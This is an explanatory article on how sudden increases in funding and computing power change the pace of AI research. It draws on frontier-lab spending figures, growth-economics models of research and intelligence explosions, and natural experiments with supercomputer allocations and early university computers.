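# How sudden large increases in funding change the pace of AI research

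## What a funding shock is and how money becomes AI research

A funding shock is a sudden, large change in the money or computing power available to researchers. The term usually refers to an increase, but a sudden cut is also a shock. AI research is prone to funding shocks because training a model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and a fairly small group of companies and investors pays for them. A frontier lab is a company or institute that trains models at or near the highest capability of its time. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind.

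Morales (2026), in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*, put the biggest technology companies' expected spending on AI infrastructure at $745 billion for 2026. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had capital spending of $376.1 billion in 2025, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker*, and that total includes data centres unrelated to AI.

What all this money does for research comes down to four questions:

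- How much faster does research go than it would have gone without the extra money?
- How soon does the difference appear?
- In which direction does the money push research? It might go to larger models, to new methods, or to whatever customers will pay for next quarter.
- Who gains? The lab that got the money may have to share the benefit with competitors, chip makers and users, and universities may lose staff to it.

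Whether a funding change is abrupt also depends on the path that people had already planned around. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates in its *Data Insights* that Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year. On that path spending doubles every six months, so a doubling over six months is expected, and a year of flat spending would be a severe negative shock.

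### Four kinds of shock

In an investment round, a company sells shares for cash, either privately or on the stock market. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 raised a record $81.3 billion, overtaking the $75 billion that SpaceX had raised in June. A company can spend cash on many things, but to train a model, its managers still have to find chips and people.

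A lab that suddenly gets more compute skips part of that search. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent capacity at Colossus, a data centre complex owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX. The investment research firm PitchBook (2026) describes a contract for more than 220,000 graphics processors at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, though either side can end it with 90 days' notice. Because SpaceX already owned the processors, Anthropic did not have to wait for them to be made, but the deal also added none to the world's supply. SpaceX's AI division competes with Anthropic, and a large gain for one lab can be a much smaller gain, or none, for the field.

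Under a public programme, a government gives out money or computing time, usually to applicants who meet published rules. The recipients tend to have far smaller budgets than the large AI companies. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's count, or a little over $100 million a day. A university department that received one day's worth of that spending would be doing a different kind of research by the following year.

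Sudden cuts can also occur when an investor backs out, a new government cancels a programme, or an export ban closes off supply, as when the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A cut is unlikely to simply reverse the effects of an increase. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic owes much of the money in its computing contracts whether or not it uses the capacity. (An S-1 is the prospectus that a company files before selling shares to the American public.) If a lab with such contracts lost its income, it would still owe that money and would have to cut other spending, probably on hiring and pay.

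### From capital to a released model

Compute is computing power, measured in operations, chip-hours or dollars. A frontier lab uses it for experiments and development (R&D compute), for the final training runs that produce the models it releases, and for serving customers, since every chatbot answer takes chip time. The same chips can often do all three jobs, so a surge in customer demand can leave less compute for research even in a year when the lab's total compute grows.

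After a lab raises a large sum, the first delay is that it may not spend the money right away. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated from the prospectus that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its IPO and still had $131 billion on hand. On those figures, an analyst who dated the shock from the day of the fundraising would look for its effects too early. But a large bank balance makes suppliers more willing to sign long contracts, so the money can have an effect before the lab spends it.

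Next the lab has to turn cash into chips and staff. Chips need buildings and electricity, and the lead time is the delay between committing money and having any of these in working order. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company must arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue the capacity will bring in. *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that only $70.7 billion of that total falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some of the capacity comes into service only between 2028 and 2031. Headline commitments are therefore a poor guide to how much compute researchers can use this year.

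Some of the money also goes to higher prices. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI might speed up its own development, splits growth in a lab's research spending into growth in prices and growth in real inputs. If a lab doubles its spending while chip rents and salaries rise by half, it gets only a third more chips and people. When every lab raises money at once and bids for the same few hundred experienced researchers, a good part of the new money may go to higher pay.

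Once a lab has chips and staff, it runs experiments, which take most of the research money. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' spending on R&D compute, which covers both experiments and final training runs, with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models. Final runs took 9.6% of the money at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. OpenAI's experiments and other development work cost about $4.5 billion of its $5 billion total. The percentages are rough, because Denain and Wu had to assume chip rental prices and how heavily each company used its chips. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on a single video model that may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. But final runs took a small share of the spending at all three companies,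 even though the companies differ enormously in size.

The rest of the money pays for small-scale trials of new ideas, for generating artificial training data, and for training models that never reach the public. Little of this is wasted, since researchers still learn from a failed experiment what to leave out of the expensive final run. Crashed jobs and chips that stand idle between experiments do waste money. Denain and Wu note that research work uses chips less efficiently than final runs do, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on training. This gap is likely to widen if a lab triples its chips faster than it can organise the work for them.

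Good experiments produce software progress, meaning better algorithms, data and training methods that give more capability from the same compute. Cunningham and colleagues measure it as "algorithmic efficiency", which rises as the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls. The training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5 times a year. The other estimates they list range from 1.5 times a year, for the first stage of training at small scale, to 10 times a year for all stages together. Part of that range comes from measuring different things, but even the two estimates that cover every stage of training differ widely, at 3.5 and 10 times a year. This uncertainty about the normal pace makes it hard to tell whether a funding shock has changed it.

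Some of the software progress that one lab's investors pay for also ends up in competitors' products. Competitors pick up ideas from publications and rumours, or train their own models on a leading model's answers. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models.

The lab then combines its best methods with a large block of compute in a final training run, tests the model and releases it. A funding shock can improve that model in two ways. The lab can make the run bigger, which requires no new ideas and works as soon as the chips are ready. Or it can do more research beforehand to get more out of each chip, which takes longer. Only the second way speeds up research, but the two are easy for outsiders to confuse because both produce a better model.

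If customers like the model, their payments add to the money available for research. Forlini reports that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute, its largest operating expense.

### Measuring the response

Elasticity is the usual measure of how strongly research responds to money. It is the percentage change in an outcome that follows a 1% change in an input. If 1% more compute makes research 0.3% faster, the elasticity of research speed with respect to compute is 0.3.

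That number is made up, but it illustrates how quickly returns can shrink. If the elasticity stays at 0.3 throughout, doubling compute multiplies research speed by 2^0.3, or about 1.23, and making research twice as fast takes ten times the compute. It is uncertain whether an elasticity stays constant over such a range, since most measurements come from much smaller changes. Cunningham and colleagues define elasticity with all other inputs held fixed, but a lab with new money tends to buy chips and hire people in the same year.

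An elasticity also needs an outcome to measure. Individual benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, wear out as models approach full marks. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets round this by combining many of them, 41 according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, into a single scale. The statistical model, set out in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. It gives each AI model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and then chooses the values that best fit the known results, using the formula

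expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual reasoning puzzles with a difficulty of 145.4, a model at 140 should score 25% and a model at 150 should score 72%.

The index is useful for studying funding shocks because Epoch calculates it from test results only, with no assumption about how much compute a model used. Researchers can therefore compare it with spending without circular reasoning. Cunningham and colleagues take a figure from Epoch's data which implies that tripling a model's training compute, with methods unchanged, adds about seven points. The main risk in using the index is mistaking this effect for faster research, since a lab with new funding can gain those points just by renting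 three times as many chips for its final training run. To isolate software progress, researchers first need to remove the effect of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, includes a method for doing so.

### Why money and progress rise together

Labs with more money have generally made more progress. But money goes to labs that are already succeeding, which economists call reverse causation, so we can't estimate the elasticity of progress with respect to funding directly from this pattern.

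Anthropic's flotation is a clear case of AI progress attracting funding. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the company's annual rate of revenue went from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the first three months of 2026. Investors put in $81.3 billion in November 2026, too late to have paid for the models that earned that revenue. But earlier investors had paid for much of the work on those models, so funding and capability each affect the other, and a chart of funding against capability shows the two effects added together.

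The error can be large. Suppose money has no effect on progress, but each lab's budget grows by 1% for every 1% of progress it makes. Budgets also vary for unrelated reasons, by about as much as progress does. An analyst who fits a line predicting progress from budgets will find an elasticity of 0.5, even though the true elasticity is zero.

Checking whether the funding or the progress came first doesn't help much either. Cunningham and colleagues observe that most of what labs spend comes from investors acting on their expectations, rather than from current revenue. Investors who hear about a promising unreleased model may put in their money months before the public sees any improvement. The funding then appears first in the records, even though the progress attracted it. An outside event can also drive both at once. For example, a published discovery may improve models and excite investors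 in the same month.

The direct solution would be an experiment in which labs give research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute, then compare the results. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this but concede that it would be expensive. As a cheap substitute, they propose asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Without such trials, the best evidence tends to come from natural experiments, in which events or rules, rather than the quality of the work, decide who gets more of a resource. Suppose a national computing centre ranks 200 proposals and has room for 100. The proposals ranked 100 and 101 will be nearly identical, unlike the best and the worst, but only one of the two teams gets the chips. If researchers compare enough such pairs across many rounds, any lasting difference in results is probably due to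 the compute.

The comparison is valid only if nobody adjusted the scores to lift a favoured team above the cut-off. The measured effect will be too small if the losing teams found chips elsewhere or learned from the winners' papers. The result applies to teams near the cut-off and to the amounts of compute that such centres hand out. It may be quite accurate for a university group getting its first hundred chips, yet provide little evidence about a frontier lab getting its next hundred thousand.

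## What economic theory predicts when research money jumps

Economists usually describe research with an equation that goes back to a 1995 growth model by Charles Jones. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write it for a single AI company as

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ.

A is the company's software level, which doubles when its researchers find a way to train an equally good model with half the compute. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast A rises. K is R&D compute, L is labour, and F is a function that combines the two into research effort. The constant θ only sets the scale.

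The exponent φ describes how past progress affects the next step. With φ = 1, a team of fixed size improves its software by the same percentage every year, however good the software already is. With φ below 1, ideas get harder to find and the team's percentage gains shrink. At φ = 0, for example, the team adds the same absolute amount each year, which is a smaller percentage of A as A grows.

The exponent λ sets the parallelisation penalty, which is the loss from duplicated work when more research is done at the same time. If λ = 1, there is no penalty, and doubling the effort doubles the speed of research. If λ = 0.5, a lab must quadruple its effort to double its speed.

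Economists have found φ below 1 in almost every case they have studied. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives the example of computer chips. Chip makers doubled the number of transistors on a chip every two years for decades, but by the end each doubling took 18 times the research effort it had in the early 1970s, which implies a φ of about 0.8. For the US economy as a whole, Jones gets roughly −2, assuming no parallelisation penalty. The effect of a funding shock depends heavily on where AI research falls in this wide range, or outside it.

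### The speed-up fades but the lead remains

Suppose a lab's software level triples every year and φ = 0. The lab can sustain this only if F^λ also triples every year, so its research inputs are already growing fast. An investor then gives it enough money to do research 2.5 times as fast. Its inputs jump immediately, then keep growing from the new level at the old rate.

If A starts at 1, it would have reached 3^t after t years on the old path. On the new path it reaches 1 + 2.5 × (3^t − 1). Dividing the new path by the old one gives

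2.5 − 1.5/3^t.

So the lab's software is 2.0 times as good after one year as it would have been without the extra money, and 2.33 times as good after two years. The ratio approaches 2.5. A lab that improves its software threefold every year takes about ten months to improve it 2.5-fold, so the money eventually puts the lab about ten months ahead of where it would have been.

The growth rate, by contrast, jumps to 2.5 times normal on the first day but falls to 1.5 times normal after six months, 1.25 times after a year and 1.07 times after two. The lab is still spending far more than it would have done, but its software is now more advanced and so harder to improve. Eventually the extra effort is only just enough to keep the software tripling. The lab would lose its lead without the extra money, though an analyst who looked at the growth rate in the third year might conclude that the money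 had stopped working.

Economists call this a level effect, as opposed to a growth effect. Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026) get the same result in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, which models a whole economy with physical capital as well as research. Spending a larger share of income on research raises the long-run level of output, but the long-run growth rate depends on population growth. They also find that the boost needn't fade smoothly. If past discoveries make new ones hard enough to find, and old knowledge goes out of date, the economy can swing between fast and slow innovation. Their most dramatic examples use parameter values meant to stress-test the theory, and they don't claim that any real economy looks like that.

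How quickly does the boost fade? Jones gives a formula for the time until half of the extra growth has gone:

half-life = ln((g₀ + g*)/g₀) / ((1 − φ) · g*),

where g₀ is the growth rate just after the shock and g* the normal one. In the example above, the half-life is a little under four months. For an economy that normally grows at 1% a year and jumps to 2%, it is 14 years if φ = −2 and about two centuries if φ = 0.8. Boosts to AI research should fade much sooner than boosts to whole economies, mostly because AI software improves so much faster to begin with.

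A level effect can still be large. Jones estimates that more than 80% of the growth in US income per person since 1950 came from changes that have only level effects, such as longer schooling and a rising share of people working in research.

The size of the lead is sensitive to φ. The table repeats the worked example for other values of φ, still assuming that software tripled every year before the shock and that research speed then jumped 2.5-fold.

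| φ | Software relative to old path after one year | After two years | Eventually | Lasting lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.35 | 1.36 | 1.36 | 3 months |
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.33 | 2.5 | 10 months |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 6.25 | 20 months |
| 0.8 | 3.7 | 8.5 | 98 | 50 months |
| 1 | 5.2 | 27 | no limit | keeps growing |

The lead also depends on whether the extra funding continues. Suppose, again with φ = 0, that the investor provides the extra money for only one year and the lab's inputs then return to their old path. At the end of that year, the lab's software is at twice the level it would have reached without the money, but the ratio falls to 1.33 a year later and 1.11 a year after that. Over those two years, the lead shrinks from nearly eight months to about one, because what the lab learned with the extra money becomes a smaller share of everything it knows.

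Or suppose the lab keeps its new budget but never increases it. It stays ahead of its old path for about a year and a half, then falls behind. If its competitors are all growing fast, a huge funding round followed by flat spending could turn out worse than steady growth without the round.

### When a lab can buy chips faster than it can hire

A lab with new money may be able to rent ten times as many chips, but it will struggle to find ten times as many good researchers. How much this holds it back depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily compute can replace researchers' labour, or the reverse. Economists often use a form of F that keeps this elasticity constant. With equal weights on compute and labour, it is

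F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ),

and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). As ρ approaches 0 the elasticity approaches 1, and the formula becomes F = √(K × L), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case. If ρ is negative the elasticity is below 1, and a shortage of either input becomes a bottleneck. At ρ = −0.2, for instance, the elasticity is about 0.83.

The next table shows how much research effort rises when compute increases and labour stays fixed.

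| Compute multiplied by | Effort if ρ = 0 | Effort if ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 10 |
| Any amount | no limit | 32 at most |

If the lab could multiply both its staff and its compute by ten, effort would rise tenfold in both columns. With ten times the compute but the same staff, effort already rises by much less than tenfold, even in the Cobb-Douglas case, and the parallelisation penalty adds to this loss.

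The ceiling of 32 comes from Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note about the opposite situation, in which a lab has unlimited AI researchers and a fixed stock of chips. With equal weights, the ceiling is the same whichever input is fixed. It is very sensitive to ρ. Research can go at most twice as fast if ρ = −1, four times as fast if ρ = −0.5, about 100 times as fast if ρ = −0.15, and about 1,000 times as fast if ρ = −0.1.

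Forethought doubts that these ceilings hold at extreme values. One reason is that economists estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold. As the table shows, formulas with and without a ceiling give almost the same answer for a doubling, so economists can hardly distinguish them using data from that range. Estimates of ρ over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around whatever they have plenty of. There are also several ways to improve AI, some of which need few large experiments, so a lab can switch to whichever is least bottlenecked.

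Forethought also thinks the implied ceilings are too low. A ρ of −0.4, about what economists have estimated for US manufacturing, would mean that an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers could make software progress only six times faster. Forethought considers any ceiling below tenfold implausible, because such researchers could design better experiments, run them at smaller scale and stop the bad ones early. Its best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0.

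Some of Forethought's other arguments explain why scarce compute might not hold back plentiful labour. It points out, for example, that AI systems that do research could become smarter as well as more numerous, and that better software lets the same chips run more experiments. These arguments are less relevant to a lab with 100,000 new processors and the same 200 researchers, unless AI systems can do some of the researchers' work.

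The equation may also count compute in the wrong way. Whitfill and Wu try a version in which progress depends on how many experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest models, so K becomes research compute divided by training compute. In that version, a lab that doubles both gets no extra research effort. It trains a bigger model, but each useful experiment then needs twice as much compute. The two versions give opposite answers about whether labour can readily replace compute. Forethought objects that the world's capacity for near-frontier experiments has shrunk over the past decade, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed as a result, which suggests that small experiments have been good enough so far.

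At the opposite extreme, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that compute for experiments is effectively the only input to research. On that assumption, adding researchers, human or AI, has no effect, while ten times the compute gives ten times the research effort. So people who think compute is the bottleneck should be pessimistic about AI speeding up its own development, and optimistic about how much a sudden delivery of chips can speed it up.

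Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives another reason chips might matter more than the basic equation suggests. Some innovations help only in large training runs, so a lab may find it hard to make fast software progress without also training bigger models. If that is right, part of what looks like software progress after a funding shock will have depended on the extra training compute.

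A very large shock might also run into a limit that λ doesn't capture. With any λ above zero, a lab can progress as fast as it likes with enough research effort. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to build and test one improvement before starting the next. Training runs are also partly sequential, since many computations have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a lab run more experiments at once, but they don't make any single experiment finish sooner.

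Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort a lab can use at once. The ceiling rises as the lab gets better at dividing and coordinating work, for example with software that manages teams of AI agents. Trammell thinks a lack of research inputs has usually limited research more than this ceiling has. But inputs have rarely jumped tenfold, and researchers have barely begun to study where the ceiling lies.

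### How better AI could make the boost last

So far L has stood for people. If AI systems can do researchers' work, they belong in L too, and every improvement in software lets a lab run more of them on the same chips. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that when AI systems do all the work, the exponent on A rises from φ to φ + λ. This is because L becomes the amount of AI labour, which is compute multiplied by the software level, A.

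A higher exponent puts the lab in a lower row of the first table. With φ = 0 and λ = 0.5, the total is 0.5, and the same jump in research speed gives a lasting lead of twenty months instead of ten. If the total is exactly 1, the boost never fades. Above 1, progress keeps accelerating even if the lab never adds chips or researchers, and the funding shock only makes the acceleration happen sooner.

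Reaching 1 is hard, and it again depends on substitution. Whitfill and Wu show that the full φ + λ applies only if the elasticity of substitution is above 1. In the Cobb-Douglas case with equal weights, the total is φ + λ/2, because half of the effort comes from research compute, which doesn't grow on its own. If the elasticity is below 1, the fixed stock of research compute eventually limits the effort, and only φ counts. Acceleration would then require φ above 1, which they consider fairly implausible because a human team of constant size could then set off an explosion without any help from AI.

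Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, breaks research into tasks and finds that AI has to improve in two ways at once for research to take off. It has to take over a growing share of the tasks, or the work that only humans can do will become the bottleneck. It also has to become more efficient, getting more work out of each chip, or the lab will spread a fixed number of chips over more and more tasks. Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, and efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of them. The 49% depends on the ranges that Tadepalli chose for uncertain inputs, and the model leaves out bottlenecks in compute for training and experiments, so the figure is not a probability that AI research will take off. A one-off purchase of chips raises the number of AI researchers once, which is another level effect, and doesn't change either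 condition.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that AI can sustain the acceleration of its own development if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by at least 15%. They compare this threshold with a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speed-up from using Claude. Anthropic's models had improved by 16 points since early 2025, so the speed-up works out to about 9% per point. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true gain per point was probably even lower, but they expect it to rise as models improve.

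Even if a lab crosses such a threshold, it may not stay above it. Suppose a training process has two parts that each use half the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Progress may be very fast for a while, but even if AI reduces the compute for that part to zero, the whole process will be only twice as efficient as before. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) suggests that a spurt may be the normal pattern. Each new generation of models finds the improvements within its reach and then runs out, like a picker who can reach apples only up to a certain height. Each generation therefore brings a one-time jump, whereas the standard equation would give a lasting acceleration.

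Feedback also takes time, because a lab has to develop and train a better model before that model can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If the exponent on A is above 1, the software level in the smooth equation reaches infinity by a definite date. Ord shows that this can't happen if the generation time has a minimum, however small. Growth may still be faster than exponential, but it comes in steps. More money may do little to shorten the generation time if, as Trammell argues, extra chips don't make individual experiments finish sooner.

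Better models also bring in money for more compute, which creates a second, slower feedback loop alongside AI's direct effect on research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the two loops together. Growth can become explosive if their combined effect outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas, even if neither loop is strong enough by itself. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to explosive growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't change that result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough.

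For a single lab, revenue is probably the most common way for one funding shock to have lasting effects. The first increase in funding produces a better model, which brings in the next increase. But this loop also makes K depend on A, so anyone who fits the research equation to a lab's records faces a reverse causation problem.

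## Natural experiments with computing power

Universities that own powerful supercomputers publish more than those that don't. A team led by the computer scientist Amy Apon measured departments' efficiency by comparing the papers and doctorates they produced with their staff numbers and their graduate students' test scores. Chemistry departments at universities with top-ranked supercomputers were twice as efficient as the rest, according to HPCwire's *Making the Case for HPC Just Got Easier* (2015), and civil engineering departments were 35% more efficient, though some other subjects showed no gain. The supercomputers may not have caused these differences, because a university that can afford one can probably also afford better researchers.

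Two newer studies use natural experiments to get closer to cause and effect.

### Supercomputer time cut by a formula

*Innovation Under Resource Constraints* (Boudou and McKeon, 2024) studies XSEDE, a programme through which the US National Science Foundation allocated time on a network of supercomputers until 2022. Researchers could apply every quarter with a detailed plan and test runs of their code. A committee of about 60 computational scientists judged how much computing each project needed. The reviewers wrote their individual assessments without knowing how much time was available or how much other applicants had requested.

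The recommendations usually added up to more time than the machines had. XSEDE staff therefore cut them with a formula:

award = (1 − G) × (R₁ + F × R₂) × S.

R₁ is the recommended computing time for NSF-funded work, and R₂ is the rest of the recommended time, which the factor F reduces. S limits the cuts to small projects. G is the general cut, set just high enough to keep the total time awarded within the time available. Two equally good projects of the same size and with the same funding could therefore get different shares of the time they needed because one applied in a busier quarter or for a busier machine.

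The sample has 711 grants from 2015 to 2022, which produced an average of 6.4 papers each. The regression compares grants in the same field that started in the same year, to test whether those that got a larger share of their recommended time produced more papers. It holds constant the size of the recommendation and the proportion of NSF funding, because both are part of the formula. The share a grant received was unrelated to the lead researcher's seniority, university, earlier papers or earlier citations, so these are unlikely to bias the comparison.

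Boudou and McKeon report that ten percentage points more of the recommended time led to about 15% more papers, but their regression table implies an increase of about 9%. The coefficient is 0.902 on a logarithmic scale, so ten points multiply the number of papers by e^0.0902, or about 1.09. The 15% seems to come from dividing the effect of a hundred-point increase, 146%, by ten, which overstates the effect because the percentages compound.

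The error affects what the result implies about returns to compute. The average grant in the regression received 85% of its recommended time, so ten more percentage points gave it about 12% more compute. If 12% more compute produced 15% more papers, the elasticity would be above 1, and doubling a project's compute would more than double its output. In an appendix, Boudou and McKeon estimate the elasticity directly and get 0.61, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.25 to 0.97. Returns therefore diminish, as the theory predicts, but they are still high, since doubling the compute gives about 53% more papers.

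The same slip affects some of their other results, though it doesn't always exaggerate the effect. The table compares the effects they describe with those their coefficients imply.

| Effect of ten more percentage points | As described | From the coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | +15% | +9% |
| Popularity of topics, average paper | −5% | −7% |
| Popularity of topics, least conventional paper | −8% | −16% |
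| Number of concepts per paper | +5% | +4% |
| Topics in the grant's newest-themed paper | 4 years newer | 0.4 years newer |

Researchers with more compute also moved further from their own earlier work, but only in their most exploratory papers. Neither average citations nor journal quality changed detectably, but the least-cited paper from each grant got about 6% fewer citations for every ten points.

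Some of these findings may only reflect how many papers each grant produced. If one grant produces ten papers and another produces five, the newest of the ten will tend to be newer than the newest of the five, and the least cited will tend to have fewer citations, even if compute has no effect on what people study. The results for newer topics, unfamiliar topics and lower citations are all based on such extremes. The shift towards less popular and broader topics is more convincing because it also shows up in the average paper.

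### How far to trust the XSEDE result

Boudou and McKeon left out 230 of the 1,063 grants in the original data because they could find no papers from them. They also dropped 112 whose lead researchers they couldn't identify in the publication database, and ten others. The estimate therefore covers only how many papers a successful project produces, and doesn't show whether compute turns failures into successes. Grants with larger shares were no more likely to make it into the sample, which is somewhat reassuring, but the test is too imprecise to rule out a modest difference. The main regression uses only 523 of the remaining 711 grants, because the others had no comparable grant in the same field and year.

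Renewals could also reintroduce reverse causation. XSEDE expected a project to show some progress before renewing its grant, and reviewers might look for a publication. New machines ended most of the shortage in 2021. A project from 2017 that published well and kept renewing could reach the years of nearly full awards, while one that published little might have dropped out before then. The first project's papers would then have raised its average share, rather than a larger share leading to more papers. Controlling for total recommended time, which grows with every renewal, should remove some of this bias. Boudou and McKeon argue that renewals, if anything, make their estimate too low because the formula cuts larger recommendations more deeply, but they don't account for the increase in supply in that argument.

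XSEDE never gave a project more than it needed, which is a bigger limitation for understanding funding shocks. At least a quarter of the grants received the full recommended amount, and nine in ten received 59% of it or more. The study therefore measures the harm from moderate shortages, which might not resemble the benefit of an unexpected surplus.

In the same regression, when two projects received the same share of their recommended computing time, the one with twice the recommended time produced only about 21% more papers. This compares different projects, so it isn't a causal estimate. But it suggests that extra compute helps much less when the size of each experiment grows along with it, as in the version of Whitfill and Wu's equation that counts only near-frontier experiments.

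Very little of the work was AI. The most common fields were materials research, with 56 grants, biophysics, and materials engineering, and computer science was not among them. Two of the ten most used systems consisted of graphics processors, the chips AI researchers have relied on since about 2012, and those two supplied around 6% of the ten systems' total computing.

The estimates may still change. A CV from June 2026 lists the paper as under revision for the journal *Organization Science* (Boudou, 2026).

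### When universities got their first computers

In *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science*, Aldighieri and Malpassi (2026) study a much larger jump. ENIAC, completed in 1946, was about 1,000 times faster than its mechanical predecessors. Computers then spread slowly through American universities, mainly because they were expensive. A UNIVAC I cost $1.5 million in 1951, or about $15 million in today's money. New York University got one in November 1952 through a joint venture with the Atomic Energy Commission, and the manufacturer gave one to the University of Chicago in May 1958. By 1969, all 184 universities in the study had a computer.

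Until the late 1960s, researchers could rarely use a computer outside their own campus. Staff at Oregon State had access to a machine at UCLA by telephone and post, but some still had to travel to Los Angeles to fix their programs. The date a university installed its first computer is therefore a good measure of when its researchers got access. Aldighieri and Malpassi collected these dates from 82 old surveys and from university archives, and linked them to about 650,000 papers.

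Aldighieri and Malpassi use a triple-difference design. They measure the change at each university after its computer arrived and compare it with the change over the same period at universities still waiting for one, which removes nationwide trends. A university that acquired a computer may have been growing quickly anyway, with new buildings, staff and government contracts, so they also compare subjects within the same university.

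The study sorts subjects by how much researchers calculated by hand before digital computers existed. For each subject, it finds the share of papers from 1940 to 1944 that mention things like mechanical calculators or classical numerical methods, and calls the subject calculation-heavy if that share is above the median for its broad domain. Because these papers predate digital computers, a subject can't count as calculation-heavy merely because it boomed in the 1950s.

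Here is how the design works with invented numbers for growth in publications.

| | Calculation-heavy subjects | Other subjects | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| University with a new computer | +60% | +40% | 20 points |
| University still waiting | +35% | +30% | 5 points |

The estimated effect is the first university's 20-point gap minus the second's 5-point gap, or 15 points. Subtracting the second university's gap removes the effect of anything that favoured calculation-heavy subjects across the country. A grant that raised the first university's publications in every subject by ten points would not change the estimate, because it would raise both of that university's figures equally.

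The comparison could still mislead only if something other than the computers favoured calculation-heavy subjects specifically at the universities that had just installed them. The Atomic Energy Commission, for instance, might plausibly have paid for extra physicists at the same universities where it helped pay for computers. Aldighieri and Malpassi acknowledge this possibility and reduce the risk by comparing subjects only within the same domain, such as the physical sciences.

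### Large gains where people had calculated by hand

Ten years after a computer was installed, calculation-heavy subjects in the physical sciences were producing about 15% more papers, relative to other subjects, than they would have without it. In the social sciences the figure was 10%. Citations per paper rose even more, by 22% in the physical sciences and 32% in the social sciences, again relative to other subjects. Before the computers came, calculation-heavy subjects and other subjects had hardly differed in citations.

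The triple difference can't show whether the other subjects gained too, so Aldighieri and Malpassi also estimate the effect on each subject separately, without comparing subjects within the same university. Publications rose by about 31% in subjects that had relied heavily on hand calculation (at the 90th percentile) and by 17% in those that had barely used it (at the 10th). Citations per paper rose by 51% and 24%, respectively.

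The 17% is hard to interpret because computers may have helped these subjects too, or the figure may reflect other money the university received around the same time. The 14-point difference between 31% and 17% is safer evidence, and it is close to the triple-difference result.

The number of authors grew faster in calculation-heavy subjects, so part of the increase in papers may have come from researchers who joined those subjects, perhaps from universities that had no computer. In that case, science as a whole would have gained less than the universities that got computers.

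The life and health sciences showed no clear effect, but early hand calculation predicts later computer use poorly in those domains, so the design has little power to detect an effect. Computers did contribute to biology. John Kendrew used one at Cambridge to work out the first three-dimensional structure of a protein in 1958, and won a Nobel Prize for it.

Computers also changed how people did research. Simulations, new methods and theory made up a larger share of the papers. The share of empirical work fell, though the number of empirical papers kept growing. In plasma physics, for example, researchers had written down the governing equations long before anyone could solve them.

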